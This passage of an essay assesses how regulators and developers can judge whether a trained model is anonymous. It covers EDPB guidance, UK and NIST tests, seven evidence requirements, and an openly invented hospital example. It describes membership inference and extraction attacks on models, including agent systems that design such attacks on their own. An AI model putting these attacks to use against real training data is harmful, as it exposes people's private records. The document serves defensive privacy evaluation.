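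The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied this test to AI after the Irish regulator asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that such models are not always anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that somebody could extract that person's data directly from the model or that the model would reveal it in answer to a query, even by accident.

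The opinion lists evidence that a developer can offer:

- how the developer chose the training data and removed personal details
- training methods that reduce overfitting or provide differential privacy
- limits on what the model outputs
- code reviews and theoretical analysis
- tests against attacks, including membership and attribute inference, reconstruction, and attempts to make the model repeat its training data

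No item on the list is decisive. Regulators may ask for more testing if anyone can download the model than if only employees can use it. They must also consider direct access to the model, so filtering its answers is not enough.

The Board agrees with critics of empirical defences that passing a test against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". But the Board's opinion doesn't specify how strong the attacks must be, and it names differential privacy as a useful technique without specifying what ε would be enough, so a developer could meet its wording by testing against a weak attack or by using differential privacy with an ε of 3,600.

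Wrongly judging a model anonymous can harm the people in its training data. The Board says that if a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to the model's later use. Such a company has a strong reason to want a finding of anonymity, and a weak test would help it get one.

### A regulator's version of the with-and-without test

The Board published more detailed draft rules in July 2026, in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). They update advice from 2014, and according to Inside Privacy (2026) the public could comment on them until October 30. Data are safely anonymous if they meet three criteria:

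1. **No record isolation.** The data contain no combination of values that belongs to only one person.
2. **No linkage.** Nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
3. **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that could affect them and that isn't already clear from general knowledge.

Data that fail a criterion may still be anonymous, but the developer has to investigate further.

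The third criterion matters most for trained models, which rarely contain records that anyone can pick out. To test whether an inference about John Smith comes from his data, the Board suggests producing the release twice, once from the full dataset and once without his records. The inference reflects the population at large if it works equally well both times, but if it works only with his records, the release contains information about him.

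Differential privacy is based on the same comparison, but the Board applies it differently. It removes everything about John Smith, so the unit of privacy is the person. VaultGemma's guarantee covers single sequences, so it would not settle the Board's question about someone who appears in many of them. The Board also considers one real dataset, whereas differential privacy covers every possible dataset, and the Board sets no limit like ε on how much the two releases may differ.

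The draft also says that a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it, and that an attack counts as successful even if it works on only one person. An average true positive rate of 4% therefore can't show that a model is anonymous if the attack succeeds on one patient almost every time.

However, the attacker must know which guesses to trust. In one of the Board's examples, an attacker infers the salaries of all the employees of a large organisation but gets only one right and can't tell which. The Board doesn't count this as identification. Under the same rule, the CLIOPATRA attack on a copy of Clio would count as identification, because the attacker knew which 17 patients' summaries had revealed a disease.

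The Board warns developers against relying on the common argument that nobody would bother to attack them, because an attacker's lack of motivation is hard to demonstrate and can change. A developer can still cite the resources an attack would take, relative to what the attacker would gain. A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal ban, because the parties can change or ignore it.

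### The attempt to redefine personal data

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus reforms. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes the proposal as an "entity-relative" test, meaning the same data could be personal for one organisation and not for another. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Commission wanted to take account of court rulings on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names.

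The member states removed the new definition from their draft in February 2026. They announced their final negotiating position in October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) also reports that the definition stays. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the final law could differ.

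The dispute matters less for public models. Under the Board's draft, which follows a recent court ruling, data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. If a hospital gives coded records to a research institute that cannot identify the patients, that distinction could decide whether the GDPR applies to the institute. But a model that anyone can download has to be anonymous for every likely attacker, including those with the best data and skills.

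### The British and American tests

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uses a "motivated intruder" test, which it kept in its 2025 guidance on anonymisation. The intruder is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone but starts with no special knowledge. They search the internet and public records, and ask people who may know more. The regulator doesn't normally assume the intruder has specialist skills such as hacking.

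This test is sensible for a table of hospital statistics, where the likely attacker is a journalist or a curious neighbour. It suits trained models less well. Running the likelihood ratio attack with 64 shadow models used to require a specialist, so a developer could have passed the test without trying that attack. An intruder who can ask an AI agent to write and run it now needs much less skill.

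In the United States, NIST's Special Publication 800-226 (2025) helps people judge claims of differential privacy. It arranges the relevant questions in a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top, questions such as whether the algorithm and code are correct below them, and security, access control and data collection at the base. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it. An ε of 1 means little if the code adds too little noise, and it doesn't protect patients if an employee can copy the raw records.

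NIST's pyramid applies to developers who already have a proof. None of these tests offers much guidance on how much evidence is enough when a defence has no proof.

### What a developer without a proof should show

The failures of earlier defences suggest seven requirements.

The developer should first state the threat model and the unit of privacy. Clio's developers didn't consider planted conversations in their original paper, and the attack used them. Nanayakkara and Hullman suggest asking the people in the data whom they fear, and what attackers could learn without the release. If an insurer can already buy a good estimate of someone's health from a data broker, protecting one more dataset achieves less. Nanayakkara and Hullman also distinguish relative from absolute risk. A release that raises an attacker's chance of a correct guess from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 multiplies the risk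 by five, but the attacker will still almost always be wrong. The unit should normally be the whole person, as in the Board's draft, because people care about what the model reveals about them as a whole, not about a single admission.

The developer should publish the code, because outsiders need to run the defence to attack it, and they find errors that developers miss. Hospitals can't publish patient records, but they can publish a version of the model trained on similar public data. A defence that works only while its details stay secret is also fragile, because departing employees can reveal them and documents can leak.

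People with no stake in the defence should then attack it, with full knowledge of how it works. Desfontaines notes that attacks in the tests by Aerni and colleagues did 7 to 53 times better than in the original evaluations. He adds that differential privacy gives developers a better incentive, because extra work on a proof can only improve the ε they report. Outside testers need enough time and money to test a defence thoroughly, which a $5,000 prize like the one for breaking Diffix may not provide.

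The results should cover the most exposed records, meaning several kinds of canary chosen to suit the defence and the real records that look most unusual. The developer should report the worst result, since the legal test in Europe applies to each person.

Every result needs a confidence interval. Suppose a tester creates 500 canaries and trains one model on a random 250 of them. Even if the attack wrongly flags none of the other 250, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.2%, so this test can't measure success at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The 64-model test that Aerni and colleagues used allows 16 false positives at that rate, so the actual rate probably lies between 0.06% and 0.16%. That is imprecise, but it is enough to distinguish an attack that detects 5% of the canaries used in training from one that detects 50%.

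The developer should compare the defence with DP-SGD at the same utility, using the same attacks and canaries. Without this comparison, a low attack score may only reflect a model that has learned less. The people who will use the model should help to define utility, because accuracy on a test set may not capture what they need. Nanayakkara and Hullman describe how Israel's National Registry of Live Births agreed on acceptance criteria with users before releasing synthetic data. If DP-SGD can meet such criteria at an ε of 1 or 2, the developer does not need to rely on a defence without a proof.

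Finally, the developer needs a plan for failure that states who will repeat the tests, how often, and which result would make the developer withdraw the model. The developer also has to be able to withdraw it, which is possible when the model runs on the hospital's own server but not once people have downloaded it. The Board expects developers to keep records of their anonymity tests and to reconsider their conclusions after a security incident.

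A small hospital couldn't afford to meet these requirements alone. It could more easily use a method that others have tested, but it would still have to repeat the tests on its own data.

### Why AES earned trust without a proof

Desfontaines wants people to judge privacy claims as strictly as cryptographic ones, but cryptographers also trust ciphers that nobody has proved secure. One is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects much of the world's internet traffic and stored data. People trust it because experts have tried to break it for more than 25 years. In a public competition that NIST opened in 1997, cryptographers submitted 15 designs and spent years attacking each other's. The best-known attack on the full cipher, from 2011, reduced the work of finding a 128-bit key from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2¹²⁶, which is still far beyond any computer.

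If withstanding public attacks can justify trust in AES, it could in principle do the same for a privacy defence. But three conditions helped AES, and most privacy defences don't meet them.

Every bank and phone that uses AES runs the same function, so a failed attack in one laboratory is evidence of its security everywhere it is used. A privacy defence, however, behaves differently with each dataset, model and group of settings. Hu and colleagues found that leakage varied widely between language models trained with the same method and the same ε. Tests of a defence on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence of how well it would protect a hospital's data.

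Many skilled cryptographers have also tried to break AES, partly because success would make them famous, so its survival is some evidence that it is secure. Most empirical defences have been tested only by their own developers and perhaps one outside team. Several of the best known, including InstaHide and MemGuard, failed soon after outsiders examined them closely.

The last condition is narrow and clearly defined. An attack on AES succeeds if it is faster than trying every key, and cryptographers take even an impractical one seriously as an early warning. AES started with a huge safety margin, so small improvements in attacks do no practical harm. Leakage from a model, by contrast, is a matter of degree and depends on what the attacker knows and who is in the data. Most defences leak measurably from the start, so they have little margin against better attacks.

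Heuristic DP-SGD probably comes closest to meeting these conditions. The clipping and noise have stayed essentially the same for about a decade, the code is public, and many researchers audit it. It has a proven limit on leakage to an attacker who sees every training step, though that limit is loose at a high ε. But its leakage depends on the data, so it doesn't deserve the kind of trust that AES has.

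A more useful comparison is with defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and broke six completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 of the published defences they tested, although many of the developers had tried attacks adapted to their own designs. Often the defence had made the usual attack fail without fixing the underlying weakness, as happened with MemGuard.

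Adversarial training, an empirical method that trains a model on altered inputs, has held up much better, losing only a few points of measured robustness to later attacks. It is simple, many people have attacked it, and its developers never claimed complete protection. Empirical defences don't always fail, but the record shows that a new one probably will, and that its developers' own tests are a poor way to find out.

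### Why the evidence gets older

An attack test shows what attackers could do at the time. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, so it stays available to attackers for years. The risk usually grows over that time because attack methods improve and more information about people becomes available to match against the model. The EDPB therefore recommends repeating the assessment from time to time. If the risk becomes significant, anonymous data become personal data again, and the organisation is responsible for how it uses them.

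The Board expects AI agents to make attacks faster and cheaper, and two groups have already shown that agents can design membership attacks on their own.

Tran, Kotevska and Xiong (2026), in *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)*, built a system that works in a loop:

1. One agent proposes a new attack idea in plain language, and another checks that it differs from earlier ideas. In other rounds, an agent modifies one of the best attacks so far.
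2. A programming agent turns the idea into code.
3. The system runs the attack on a set of known members and non-members.
4. An agent analyses the result and stores it in a database for later rounds.

The search tried 100 attack designs in each setting, with a five-minute limit on each, and took at most two hours. Tran and colleagues chose the best attack on one set of texts and measured it on another. The table shows the results against Pythia 1.4B when the attacker sees only the text the model writes.

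| Text source | AUC, human-designed attack | AUC, AutoMIA | TPR at 1% FPR, human-designed | TPR at 1% FPR, AutoMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv papers | 0.547 | 0.730 | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| GitHub code | 0.664 | 0.750 | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| PubMed papers | 0.689 | 0.729 | 5.3% | 10.7% |

On scientific papers from ArXiv, the human-designed attack did little better than guessing, so a developer who had tried only that attack might have called the model safe. The agents found a much stronger attack in an afternoon. They did about as well when they started without the human-designed attack, and Claude Haiku 4.5 found a stronger attack than Qwen-3-80B did. Neither model is among the strongest available in late 2026, so current agents can probably do better.

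The figures don't measure how much private data such an attack would expose. On ArXiv, AUC rose a lot, but the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which matters more to the people in the data, rose only a little. A search that rewards a high AUC will also exploit any difference between the two groups of texts, whether or not the model memorised anything. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their image tests, where a classifier that never used the target model had an AUC of 0.944 on one dataset, compared with 0.770 for the best attack the agents found.

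Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a separate system, also called *AutoMIA*, that attacks models handling both images and text. It needed ten rounds and one consumer graphics card. In one test, where GPT-4 had written the non-member texts, it raised the best AUC from 0.616 to 0.778. In a fairer test, with 500 members and 500 non-members from the same source, the best human-designed attack had an AUC of 0.716 and the best agent-designed one had 0.723, a difference that could be due to chance.

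The attacks also did worse on new data. The top five had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79 on the examples the agents had used for their search, and 0.66 to 0.74 on examples the agents had not seen. Testers who use agents should therefore measure the leak on data kept out of the search, or they will overstate it.

Both systems design only the formula that turns a model's outputs into a membership score. The experiments don't test the harder tasks of choosing the right canary for a new defence or finding a new way to query the model. Even so, they weaken developers' old excuse that designing an adaptive attack takes weeks of expert work. If an agent can try 100 designs in two hours, a developer can run such a search before every release and again every few months. Tran and colleagues warn that attackers can use the system too.

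### One invented defence, test by test

Suppose a company sells a training method called QuietFit, which stops a model from fitting any batch of records too closely and rounds the model's reported probabilities. A hospital uses it to train a diagnostic model on records from 50,000 patients. QuietFit and all the figures below are invented, except the limit in the last row, which follows from the definition of differential privacy. The true positive rates are given at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

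| Evidence | TPR | What the hospital could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio attack on random patients | 0.3% | This attack rarely detects a typical patient. |
| The same attack on 500 canaries with wrong diagnoses, across 64 models | 4% | Unusual records leak more than typical ones. |
| Outside team, attacking only the model's top diagnosis | 9% | Attackers who know the defence can catch at least 9% of such records. |
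| DP-SGD at the same accuracy, facing all the same attacks | 3% | DP-SGD leaks less, so privacy is no reason to choose QuietFit. |
| Outside team again, a year later, with AI agents | 15% | The earlier figure of 9% is out of date. |
| Proof of ε = 1 for each patient, with a tiny δ | At most 0.27% | No attacker can do better, whatever they know. |

The company would like to advertise the result in the first row, and many published defences reported only that kind of result. The second row rules out a strong guarantee. At ε = 3, no attack could have a true positive rate above 2% at that row's false positive rate, or above about 3.3% if the real false positive rate were as high as 0.16%. The attack exceeded both limits, so the method can't satisfy ε = 3, and no later proof could show that it does.

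The third row matters most for the legal test. If an attacker believes that one in ten people on a list were in the data, an attack with a true positive rate of 9% is correct for about 91% of the people it flags. If the attacker believes that one in 100 were, it is correct for about 48%. The first figure is probably high enough to count as identification. The company could reply that the canaries are artificial and that no real patient is as exposed as they are. That might be true, but it is a new claim that the hospital would have to test on its real patients with rare diseases.

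The harm also depends on what membership in the training data reveals. A visit to a general hospital reveals little about a patient, but an HIV clinic shouldn't release a model if a membership inference attack on it has a true positive rate of 9% or 3%.

On this evidence, the general hospital could justify using the model internally. Its doctors can already see the records, and it can log who queries the model and shut it down if a later test goes badly. The hospital should choose the DP-SGD version, which is just as accurate and leaks less. Neither version is suitable for public download. The rise from 9% to 15% in a year would do little damage on the hospital's server, because the hospital could respond. If thousands of people had already downloaded the model, the hospital could only tell its patients that they were less well protected than it had thought.

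Suppose the result had been better, and the outside team had caught 20 of 16,000 canaries that were in the training data and wrongly flagged 16 of 16,000 that were not, a gap well within chance. The hospital could then say that, as of the date of the test, unusual records of the kinds tested had resisted a named list of attacks by a capable team. It still could not say that the model was private, and it would have to repeat the test when it retrained the model on new patients.
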